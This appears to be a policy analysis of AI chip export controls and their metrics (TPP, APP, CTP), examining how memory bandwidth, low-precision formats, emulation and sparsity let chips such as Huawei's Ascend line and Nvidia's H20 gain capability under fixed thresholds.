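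With CloudMatrix, Huawei was compensating for limits on the chips it could make or buy, not fitting a chip to a US threshold. An Ascend 910C performs about 781 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of around 12,500, far above the threshold of 4,800. A state under a treaty that capped each chip's arithmetic could use the same method if it could afford the power and parts.

By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that its next design can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. The version prepared for an October conference has 1,024 chips, with a stated peak of 2 quintillion 4-bit operations per second and 256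 TB of shared memory. That works out to a TPP of about 7,800 per chip, well below the 910C's, so Huawei's gains are coming from memory and the size of the system.

### Stacking logic on memory

High-bandwidth memory normally sits beside the processor. A manufacturer can instead bond a logic die onto memory dies, with many short vertical connections between them. This raises bandwidth and saves energy without requiring the most advanced transistors, so it could suit Chinese companies limited to older processes. The design uses ordinary digital logic separate from the memory cells, whereas some other designs compute inside the cells.

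Suppose such a chip performed 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 10 TB/s from its stacked memory. Its TPP would be 800, below every threshold in 3A090. At two operations per byte, memory bandwidth would limit it to 20 trillion operations per second, 2.5 times the H20's limit. In prefill, it would run at a third of the H20's speed.

A stacked chip that can hold a large model is difficult to build. Only a limited amount of memory fits above or below a logic die, and heat from the logic makes the memory harder to run reliably. A small prototype can demonstrate high bandwidth without overcoming either problem. Before accepting a claim that a stacked chip on an older process matches a leading Nvidia chip, a regulator would want to see the stacked chip's memory capacity, its measured speed on a large model and evidence of volume production.

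### Controls on memory

BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory itself with a rule that took effect on 2 December 2024, though exporters had until 31 December to comply with the memory provisions. The control directly affects designs like CloudMatrix, because each Ascend 910C carries eight stacks of this memory and one system needs 3,072. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that China could not yet make such memory reliably.

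Huawei had built up a large stock of high-bandwidth memory before the control. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained 13 million stacks from Samsung before any ban, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C processors.

Patel and colleagues also describe a gap in the rule. BIS restricted memory sold on its own, but a chip containing memory could still go to China if its arithmetic performance was below the limits. They say a design company had Samsung memory packaged with a cheap logic die and shipped the package to China, where buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. They suspect that the packagers used weak solder to make removal easier. If so, the logic die was there mainly to change the product's legal category.

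In January 2026, BIS added a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 GB/s to its licensing policy for finished chips. Under the roofline model, a chip at that ceiling could generate text for a single user about 1.6 times as fast as an H20. But the ceiling applies to each chip, so a buyer can exceed it in a system by linking chips to combine their bandwidth. Two H200s, for example, have 9,600 GB/s together. Such a system needs more chips, and linking them adds delays.

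### Reasoning and agents

Memory bandwidth has become more valuable since 2024 for models that reason at length, because they generate thousands of tokens of working in the decode phase before they answer. The maths results from Gao and colleagues are the best direct evidence that cheap chips with high memory bandwidth benefit from this change.

Decode has also become a larger part of training. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Gao and colleagues timed this process for a model learning to fix software on 32 H800s. Generating the attempts, including prefill and decode, took 54% of the time, and updating the model took 23%. The H20 is poorly suited to the update but can do much of the work that precedes it. An arithmetic limit intended to restrict training therefore restricts reinforcement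 learning less than it restricts the older practice of training on existing text.

Huawei is designing for this demand. Its Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, has 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 2.4 times as much as the Ascend 950, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). "DT" stands for "decode" and "training".

The case is less clear for agents, which use tools and act over many turns. Each web page or program output an agent receives is new input to process, so these tasks can require a great deal of prefill. Heavy prefill is why the H800s did better on the game in Gao and colleagues' comparison. *Prorsa* (2026) describes agent training as involving a continuous stream of prefill alongside decode, in proportions that vary by task.

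Memory can also replace some of that arithmetic. A system that keeps the key-value cache from earlier turns doesn't have to process the same text again. Zuo and colleagues found that reusing 90% of the input raised prefill speed on CloudMatrix by a factor of 2.28, and that fetching the cache over Huawei's fast network instead of an ordinary one made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast. But reuse doesn't always make up for weaker arithmetic. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the H800s beat the H20s even with cache reuse switched on.

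Companies that own both kinds of chip can avoid much of the H20's weakness. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a system that runs the attention layers, which read the key-value cache, on H20s and the expert layers on Nvidia's L40S, which offers cheaper arithmetic. Gao and colleagues send decode-heavy tasks to H20s, and prefill-heavy tasks and model updates to H800s. Alibaba used their system for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product, Qoder. An H20 is worth more to a company that already has H800s than to one that can buy only H20s.

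## Low-precision and other number formats

A designer can also gain capability by changing a chip's number format. An older US metric excludes short formats. TPP counts each operation in proportion to its bit length, so it undervalues 4-bit arithmetic if 4-bit training can produce models nearly as good as those trained with 16-bit arithmetic. Some designs avoid multiplication altogether, and the legal definition doesn't make clear whether TPP covers them.

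### Composite theoretical performance and its successor

From 1991 to 2006, US export rules rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP). *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US control list, gives this formula for each arithmetic unit:

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

R is the unit's speed in millions of operations per second, and WL is the word length in bits. The factor in brackets is 1 at 64 bits, 1/2 at 16 bits and 3/8 at 4 bits. Because it never falls below a third, a chip with half the word length and twice the speed scored higher. CTP also rated chips that could only add or only perform simple logic operations.

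For machines with many processors, the calculation added at most 75% of the score of each processor after the first. That percentage fell as the number of processors grew or if the links between them were slow.

By 2005, experts agreed that CTP no longer ranked computers correctly, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). CTP overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers. Exporters sometimes needed proprietary design details to calculate a score, and even then experts disagreed about the result. The United States and Japan proposed a simpler metric. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, accepted it unanimously.

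The new metric, adjusted peak performance (APP), is the peak number of 64-bit or longer floating-point operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero. Counting only 64-bit or longer operations made sense in 2006, when officials were mainly worried about supercomputers running scientific simulations.

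APP is a poor guide to an AI chip's performance. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the 64-bit peak of Nvidia's B200 as 40 trillion operations per second, which yields an APP of 12 with the 0.3 weight. The newer B300 has a 64-bit peak of only 1.3 trillion and an APP of 0.39, although its 4-bit arithmetic is 50% faster than the B200's. AMD's 64-bit peak also fell, from 78.6 trillion on the MI355X to 5 trillion on the newer MI455X.

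Nvidia and AMD probably made these cuts to leave more room for AI arithmetic, and the lower APP was a side effect. The H800 is the exception, because Nvidia reduced its 64-bit speed for regulatory reasons.

### Recovering 64-bit arithmetic in software

A chip with a low APP can still produce 64-bit results by combining many low-precision operations. The main technique, the Ozaki scheme, multiplies large matrices in one of two ways.

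The original version splits every number into slices short enough for 8-bit units, multiplies the slices, then scales and adds the results. Full accuracy takes seven or eight slices per matrix, so up to 64 matrix multiplications, although software can skip those that contribute too little to affect the result.

The second version, Ozaki-II, works with remainders. To multiply 23 by 17, for example, a computer can divide both numbers by 7, 8 and 9 and keep the remainders, which are 2, 7 and 5 for 23, and 3, 1 and 8 for 17. Multiplying these in pairs and taking remainders again gives 6, 7 and 4. The only number from 0 to 503 with those remainders is 391, the correct answer. With 15 or 16 divisors close to 256, the same method reaches 64-bit accuracy in 15 or 16 matrix multiplications.

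Ozaki-II first used 8-bit integers, but Nvidia has reduced integer speed on its newest chips. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the method to 8-bit floating-point units, which remain fast. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) eliminates 64-bit hardware instructions, so even a chip with an APP of zero could perform double-precision matrix multiplication.

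Świrydowicz and colleagues tested Ozaki-II on three current chips. On the B200 and MI355X, the integer version was faster than native 64-bit arithmetic only for matrices of at least 4,096 by 4,096. The B300 benefited most because its native 64-bit arithmetic is slow. The B300 matched the B200's native 64-bit speed when it used its 8-bit floating-point units on matrices of at least 8,192 by 8,192, although its APP is only a thirtieth of the B200's.

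The emulated results were about as accurate as native ones in most tests, but they became unreliable when a matrix mixed very large and very small numbers. The researchers rescaled two matrices in a way that should leave their product unchanged. Native arithmetic gave the same answer each time, but the emulated answer grew less accurate as the rescaling became more extreme, and was visibly wrong once the scaling factors ranged from about 2⁻³⁴ to 2³⁴. Emulation also needs more memory. Multiplying two 40,960 × 40,960 matrices takes about 37.5 GB natively and 100 to 120 GB with Ozaki-II.

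A more important limit is that most scientific programs do little large matrix multiplication. After profiling 47 workloads from 11 applications and benchmarks, Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. They work for AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, but their analysis is also unfavorable to AMD's own MI455X, whose slow 64-bit arithmetic would hold back about 100 of the 131 program sections they plotted. A low APP therefore still means that a chip is poor at most simulation, but it is almost no guide to the chip's value for AI.

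Emulation also makes APP harder to calculate. Nvidia says its Rubin chip performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second in hardware, and 200 trillion for matrix multiplication with emulation. With the 0.3 weight, the chip's APP is 9.9 using the first figure and 60 using the second. In its guide, BIS calls for a software-independent rating, which favours the lower figure, but also tells exporters to use the highest rate theoretically possible.

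### How TPP changes with bit length

Unlike APP, TPP covers short number formats. The table shows TPP for the B200, using the 8-bit rate from Świrydowicz and colleagues and the ratios between formats from Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The last column shows what the score would be if BIS used CTP's word-length factor instead.

| Format | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Rate × CTP length factor |
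|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 40 | 2,560 | 40 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,125 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1,875 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 36,000 | 3,375 |

Halving the bits doubles the speed, so TPP stays at 36,000 for the three shorter formats. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can perform four times as many operations on the same chip. If those operations are just as useful, the same TPP limit allows four times as much AI work. The gain is at most twofold for developers who already train with 8 bits, as many now do.

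A designer could improve a chip like the H20, which has no 4-bit arithmetic, without raising its TPP. Adding 4-bit units that run at 592 trillion operations per second, twice the chip's 8-bit rate, would leave its TPP at 2,368 (592 × 4). If the die stayed the same size, the chip's performance density wouldn't change either.

BIS handles part of this problem well by using a chip's highest TPP across all formats. If a designer makes short formats faster than their length alone would suggest, the chip's TPP rises. The B300 performs 16-bit operations at the same rate as the B200 but 4-bit operations at six times that rate, or about 13,500 trillion per second. Its TPP is therefore 54,000 (13,500 × 4), compared with 36,000 at 8 or 16 bits.

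The remaining gain comes from formats whose speed rises in inverse proportion to their bit length. This gain matters less for a rule meant to keep one country behind another than for a treaty meant to keep all parties below a fixed level of capability. If American and Chinese developers both switch to 4 bits on chips that support it, the ratio between their computing power stays the same. But the switch would weaken the treaty, because every chip already under the limit could become more useful.

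CTP's word-length factor would reflect this change, since the B200's score triples from 16 to 4 bits. But it would also give more weight to cheap chips that only run small models at low precision, which regulators may not want to control.

### Block formats and mixed inputs

A 4-bit floating-point number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover a wider range, chips store numbers in blocks with a shared scale. MXFP4, an industry standard, gives each block of 32 numbers one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, allows scales that aren't powers of two, and adds another scale for the whole matrix.

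Suppose the largest number in a block is 9. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.5, so the 4-bit value 6 represents exactly 9. The closest scales MXFP4 offers are 1 and 2. With a scale of 1, the largest number it can store is 6. With a scale of 2, it can store 8 or 12 but nothing in between, so it rounds 9 to 8.

The shared scales raise the average storage per number to 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 bits in NVFP4. They also make TPP slightly ambiguous. BIS defines bit length as the "largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". Nvidia's circuits multiply the 4-bit numbers, then apply the 8-bit scales to the partial sums. The natural reading is that only the 4-bit numbers count as inputs, which gives the B200 a TPP of 36,000 at 4 bits. Counting the scales as inputs would raise the bit length to 8 and the TPP to 72,000.

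The definition is clearer and stricter when the inputs have different lengths. A 16-bit by 4-bit multiplier counts as 16-bit although it needs much less hardware than a full 16-bit one, so a designer who built such circuits would quickly reach a TPP limit.

Software can get much of the benefit of low-precision formats without hardware support for them. It stores a model's parameters in 4 bits and expands them to 8 or 16 bits just before multiplication. The chip's TPP stays the same, but it reads less from memory, so it generates text faster for a single user. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 39 GB, and an H20 can read it about 102 times a second, compared with 57 at 8 bits.

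The loss in quality is often small for a finished model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Nvidia's open models. On three tests of software repair, the 4-bit versions scored within half a percentage point of the 16-bit ones. The loss was larger on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the score fell from 24.4% to 22.1%.

### Training with 4-bit arithmetic

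Training in 4 bits is harder than running a finished model, because training consists of many small corrections that rounding can wipe out. Nvidia's 2025 paper describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with NVFP4, alongside an 8-bit version for comparison. The engineers combined four techniques:

- They kept about 16% of the linear layers, which do most of the multiplication, in 16-bit format. Most of these were at the end of the network.
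- They rounded corrections at random in proportion to distance. A value of 2.25, for instance, becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is right. Ordinary rounding would always give 2.
- They mixed groups of 16 numbers together before one of the multiplications, so that a single extreme value did not dominate its block.
- They scaled parameters in square blocks, so that the model used the same rounded values when it made a prediction and when it learned from the error.

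The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects that gap was partly noise.

Later experiments tested larger models and better methods. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several recipes. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured speed as well as quality. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run, which trained a 550-billion-parameter model that uses 55 billion parameters per token.

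| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Loss above comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | Just over 1.5% (8-bit) |
| Same paper | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | About 1.5% (16-bit) |
| Same paper | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | About 2.5% (16-bit) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 1.2% (16-bit) |
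| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.81% (16-bit) |
| Hu | 8 billion | 160 billion | MXFP4 | 2.11% (16-bit) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.4% (16-bit) |

The result for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less direct than the others because Nvidia did not train a complete 16-bit version. At three points in the run, the engineers copied the model, switched the copy to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The gaps at the end of these branches were 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%. The last figure is weak evidence because training was becoming unstable in both formats by then. A model trained in 16 bits from the start might also have finished further ahead than these short branches.

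Small differences in loss may not matter much in use. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that when Nvidia's engineers switched another model to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens and trained it in that format until 20.6 trillion, its loss improved but its test scores did not.

No large model in these experiments was trained entirely in 4 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues used NVFP4 for every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. It was stable when they kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia also used higher precision for the final 15% of layers, the attention projections, the embedding layers (which turn tokens into numbers) and several other parts. The 12-billion-parameter run kept the master copy of the parameters in 32-bit format.

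Short experiments can mislead. Agrusa and colleagues found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens, which is a reason for caution about Hu's results, since they end at 160 billion. Nvidia, which sells the chips, conducted most of the long runs, but it has released model weights and training recipes for others to examine.

### Measured gains in training speed

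The measured speed gains fall well short of fourfold, although the quality results are close to what a fourfold gain would require. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia chips of the same generation as the B200. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second in 16-bit format and 27,600 with Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software, 1.47 times as many. Hu's own fastest software reached 37,900, or twice the 16-bit speed. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports an overall speed gain of only about 20% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4.

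The layers left in 16 bits explain part of the shortfall. Suppose matrix multiplication took all of the training time and 15% of it stayed in 16-bit format. Running the rest four times as fast would cut the total time to 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 36% of the original, a 2.8-fold speedup. In practice, chips also spend time on attention, communication and converting numbers to 4 bits, which don't get the same speedup.

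A 4-bit model may also need more training to reach the same loss. In Nvidia's comparison, the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to close a gap of about one percentage point with the NVFP4 model. Hu's MXFP4 run was 1.98 times as fast as 16-bit training but ended 2.11% behind. If closing that gap took extra tokens at a similar rate, they would use up nearly all the time saved. This comparison is rough because the models and run lengths differ, and the penalty looks much smaller for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Still, 4-bit formats currently seem to at most double the amount of training possible under a TPP limit, well short of quadrupling it.

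### Formats on Chinese chips

Huawei is adding short formats to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 8-bit integers as the shortest format on the Ascend 910C, the chip used in CloudMatrix. The Ascend 950 adds several 8-bit floating-point formats and MXFP4. Huawei gives the 950's speed as 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, so its TPP is 8,000 at both bit lengths.

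The 910C's TPP is about 12,500, so the 950 is more than a third weaker by the US metric. But the 950 performs 2.6 times as many operations per second at 4 bits as the 910C does at 16 bits. Epoch AI writes that Huawei devoted less chip area to logic in the 950 than in the 910C. Lower-precision formats are a way for a company short of advanced manufacturing capacity to get more computation from less silicon.

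Huawei's researchers have also designed their own 4-bit format, HiF4, which uses three levels of scales over blocks of 64 numbers and takes 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4. Taghian, Peng and colleagues trained models of up to 30 billion parameters with it (*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, 2026). Without any of the usual stabilising techniques, HiF4 ended with a loss 1.55% higher than 16-bit training. The loss was 1.79% higher for MXFP4 with three such techniques, and 2.00% higher for NVFP4 with the matrix-wide scale it needs to train at all. Adding one technique brought HiF4's loss to within about 1% of 16-bit training.

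These experiments don't show how fast the 4-bit formats would run, because the researchers simulated all of them on 16-bit hardware. They write that no Ascend chip yet supports HiF4 or MXFP4 directly. That seems to conflict with Huawei's plan to release the first Ascend 950, with MXFP4 support, in early 2026, though the researchers may have been using older chips.

Huawei Cloud began selling computing on Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei raised the planned 4-bit performance of a later chip, the Ascend 960PR, to twice what had been expected.

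### Arithmetic without ordinary multiplication

TPP depends on the rate at which a chip performs "multiply-accumulate computation (D = A × B + C)". A lawyer could read this as covering any circuit that produces the result D, or only circuits that contain a multiplier. The first reading is closer to BIS's purpose, and BIS lists a wide range of processors under 3A090, including in-memory processors and programmable logic. But a company trying to avoid the controls would argue for the second. Some designs would get very different scores under the two readings.

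Ternary models are the simplest case. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so a circuit can subtract, ignore or add the other input instead of multiplying it by the weight. Suppose a chip performs the equivalent of 500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on ternary weights and 8-bit inputs. If BIS counts any operation that gives the same result as a multiply-accumulate, the TPP is 2 × 500 × 8, or 8,000, because the larger input has 8 bits. The TPP is zero if BIS counts only operations that use a multiplier. The higher score would overstate how much hardware the chip contains, since adders are much smaller than multipliers. This ambiguity doesn't arise when a ternary model runs on an ordinary Nvidia chip, because BIS rates the chip by the fastest arithmetic it can do.

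The definition is less clear about lookup tables. A chip that reads the product of two 4-bit numbers from a table of all 256 products is plainly still multiplying. But a table can also hold sums. With four 1-bit weights and four other inputs, there are only 16 possible totals, so a chip can calculate them once and then use the weights to look up the right one, replacing four multiply-accumulates with a single lookup. The definition doesn't settle whether that lookup counts as four operations, one or none, or whether its bit length is that of the weights, the original inputs or the stored totals.

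Logarithmic numbers offer a weaker loophole. A chip that stores 8 and 16 as their base-2 logarithms, 3 and 4, can multiply them by adding 3 and 4 to get 7, which stands for 128. The chip has still multiplied the values, and ordinary floating-point circuits also add exponents when they multiply, so BIS would have a strong case for counting these operations at the bit length of the stored code. As with any short format, the chip would then have an advantage only if the code gave better results than other formats of the same length.

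Stochastic computing represents a number between 0 and 1 as a random stream of bits, in which the share of ones equals the number. A single AND gate, which outputs a one only when both inputs are one, can multiply two independent streams. The gate processes one bit from each stream at a time, but a stream needs at least 256 bits to approach the resolution of an 8-bit number, and far more to make random error that small. If BIS counts every gate operation as a 1-bit multiplication, multiplying two 256-bit streams adds 32 times as much to the score as an ordinary 8-bit multiplication. If it counts only finished products, the exporter has to decide what bit length to assign them, because the streams have no fixed length.

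CTP handled some of these designs better than TPP does. It rated a chip without a multiplier by its additions, and a chip with neither a multiplier nor an adder by its logic operations, so a ternary processor could not have scored zero. BIS could restore that coverage by counting any circuit that produces the same result as a multiply-accumulate, but it would still need a rule for how many multiply-accumulates a single table lookup replaces.

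## Structured sparsity

A chip can also run faster by skipping multiplications by zero, and BIS does not count this speed-up in TPP. Sparsity is the share of zeros in a matrix. Developers usually create it by pruning, which means setting the least important of a model's weights (its learned parameters) to zero. Nvidia's datasheets list a twofold speed-up from sparsity, but the measured gain on its chips is well short of that. A chip designed around sparsity can gain more.

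### How the 2:4 pattern works

Nvidia's data-centre chips since the A100 can skip zeros that follow the 2:4 pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the mechanism. Suppose the chip has to multiply the weights 0, 3, 0 and −2 by the inputs 5, 1, 4 and 2 and add up the results.

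1. Before the model runs, software stores only 3 and −2, each with a two-bit index of its position in the group (1 and 3, counting from 0).
2. The chip reads the indices and selects the inputs in those positions, which are 1 and 2.
3. It calculates 3 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −1, using two multiply-accumulates instead of four.

The circuits get through the matrix in half the time without performing more multiplications per second. Manufacturers count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which raises the A100's stated 8-bit speed from 624 trillion to 1,248 trillion operations per second.

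This kind of sparsity is structured because the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which makes the amount and location of the data the chip must read predictable. In unstructured pruning, developers remove weights wherever they matter least. This can shrink some models nearly 13-fold without losing accuracy, but Mishra and colleagues write that chips gain little speed from the irregular gaps and sometimes slow down, even when 95% of the weights are zero.

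Weights stay the same once training ends, so developers can prune them in advance and retrain the model to compensate. Activations, the intermediate values a model calculates, change with every input, so the chip has to find and compress their zeros as it runs. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026) found that over 90% of certain activations were zero in models that set negative values to zero.

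*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) also treats mixture-of-experts models as sparse in a wider sense. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses under 6% of its parameters on any one token. This saves far more arithmetic than 2:4 pruning and needs no special circuits, so a limit on chips cannot account for it.

### The dense-only rule

If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, BIS uses the dense value as the chip's TPP. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists the chip's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, with a footnote that this figure assumes sparsity and is half as high without it. Using the sparse figure would double the chip's TPP from 15,832 to 31,664.

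The rule keeps a seller's advertised sparse speeds from inflating a chip's TPP. A chip with the H20's dense TPP of 2,368 would score 4,736 if BIS used the doubled rate, enough for 3A090 to control it. The dense figure is also more realistic for most buyers. SemiAnalysis writes that Nvidia quotes its headline speeds with 2:4 sparsity, "which no one uses".

But BIS also leaves out any real gain from sparsity. A designer can make a chip's sparse mode faster without raising its TPP, and a buyer who prunes models well gets more performance from the same licence-free chip.

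### Measured gains in inference

In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) timed the linear layers of language models, which do most of the matrix multiplication. Adding 2:4 sparsity to 8-bit arithmetic made these layers 1.42 times as fast on an H100, and between 1.33 and 1.65 times as fast on two other Nvidia chips. Qin then ran all of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on an H100. The sparse version processed prompts 27% faster than the dense one and generated text 16% to 18% faster.

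The model needed substantial retraining before it was usable. The table shows Qin's results for 8-bit versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| Pruned, not retrained | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| Pruned, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
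| Pruned, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

Qin used only 250 problems, so the last model's lead over the dense one is probably noise. The two retrained models have almost the same perplexity, yet one solves twice as many problems as the other. Their training data also differed, so the longer training may not be the only reason. Perplexity alone would not have shown most of the damage, which is a reason to distrust claims of harmless pruning based only on that measure.

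Several things keep the gain below two:

- Attention and other parts of the model don't get faster. If linear layers take three-quarters of the time, making them 1.42 times as fast speeds up the whole task only 1.28 times, close to what Qin measured.
- The indices take up space. Four 8-bit weights occupy 32 bits, and the compressed version occupies 20. When memory bandwidth is the limit, as it often is in text generation, the speed-up cannot exceed 1.6.
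- Only one of the two matrices can be sparse, so the chip still has to read all of the other.
- Sparse software is often less well tuned. With 16-bit numbers, the sparse model processed prompts slightly more slowly than the dense one.

*CAST* (2025) reports larger gains for models trained with sparsity in mind, which generated text 1.40 to 2.09 times as fast as dense ones. Halving the arithmetic could at most double the speed, so some of the 2.09-fold speedup probably comes from other differences between the sparse and dense software.

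Developers can also prune fewer weights than the 2:4 pattern requires. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *SlideSparse*, write that strict 2:4 pruning cut the reasoning accuracy of the Chinese model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%. They built software that lets Nvidia's 2:4 circuits run a milder pattern, in which only two of every eight weights are zero. The software made a 7-billion-parameter model 1.33 times as fast, the most that removing a quarter of the multiplications can achieve.

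For a party under a TPP limit, lower precision is usually a better first step than sparsity. Neither moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic nor using 2:4 sparsity changes TPP, but Qin found that dense 8-bit arithmetic was faster than sparse 16-bit arithmetic on all three chips, with a fifth to a sixteenth of the error. Sparsity becomes useful once a chip has no shorter format left, which happens at 8 bits on an H100 because it has no 4-bit arithmetic.

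Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, supports 4-bit arithmetic, but its sparse 4-bit mode works less well. It keeps or drops numbers in adjacent pairs, which discards more information. Qin measured a 1.4-fold speed-up, but after retraining on a billion tokens the pruned model solved only 13.2% of the maths problems, compared with 46.0% for the dense 4-bit version.

Few developers seem to think 2:4 sparsity is worth the trouble. Qin notes that vLLM, one of the most widely used programs for running language models, dropped support for it in 2026 because few people used it.

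### Sparse training

*Compression Trinity* (2026) explains why training is harder to speed up. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, the groups of four lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped. The chip then adds across the groups rather than along them, so four consecutive numbers may all be non-zero.

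Madhyastha and colleagues at Meta avoided this problem by pruning the swapped matrix separately. They also compressed activations into a much sparser format, which keeps only four columns of each block and then applies the 2:4 pattern to those. In isolated tests, this format made some multiplications six to seven times as fast, compared with about 1.5 times for 2:4 pruning of the weights. Training with sparse steps alone made the models slightly worse, so the researchers finished each run with ordinary dense steps.

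Madhyastha and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 30,000 steps of each kind. Its final loss was 2.755, compared with 2.758 for a fully dense run, and both models averaged 52.7% on six standard tests. They estimated an overall speed-up of 1.35 times from the isolated timing tests, but did not time a complete run.

The researchers' speed-up figure of 1.39 for a 7-billion-parameter model is hard to accept. That model also matched its dense counterpart, but 38,000 of its 48,000 steps were dense. If the comparison run had the same number of steps, the speed-up could not exceed 1.26 even if the sparse steps took no time. With the researchers' estimated 2.2-fold speed-up per sparse step, it would be about 1.13.

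On this evidence, 2:4 sparsity increases the amount of inference a party can do under a TPP limit by perhaps a quarter, and the amount of training of larger models by less than that. BIS loses little by ignoring sparsity on chips like the H100.

### Chips built for sparse work

The dense-only rule could miss much more on a chip designed mainly for sparse matrices. Moffett AI, a start-up in Shenzhen, sells inference cards that can increase performance 32-fold through sparsity, according to *Moffett Chip Targets AI Sparsity* (Joshi). In the presentation *Moffett Antoum*, the company's co-founder, Xiao (2023), says the chip can keep as few as one weight in 32 and also handles dense matrices.

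Each chip performs 29.5 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second in its main circuits, for a TPP of 236. A separate vector processor adds about 59, bringing the total to 295. The largest card, the S30, carries the equivalent of three chips, with a combined TPP under 900, below the lowest 3A090 threshold of 1,600.

At the full 32-fold rate, the main circuits of one chip would score 7,552 and those of an S30 would score 22,656, which is more than the H100's dense TPP. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether BIS counts the skipped operations.

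Moffett's benchmark entries suggest that part of the claimed gain is real. The company entered the open division of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, because the closed division does not allow sparsity, according to ServeTheHome. Closed-division entrants must run comparable models, and HPCwire (2022) notes that sparse entries can spoil the comparison. An S30 classified 96,597 images per second with ResNet-50, an image-recognition model that normally needs about 8 billion operations per image. That is equivalent to about 770 trillion operations per second, nearly nine times the card's dense peak. The gain is large but far below 32-fold, and ResNet-50 is a small, old model that tolerates pruning well.

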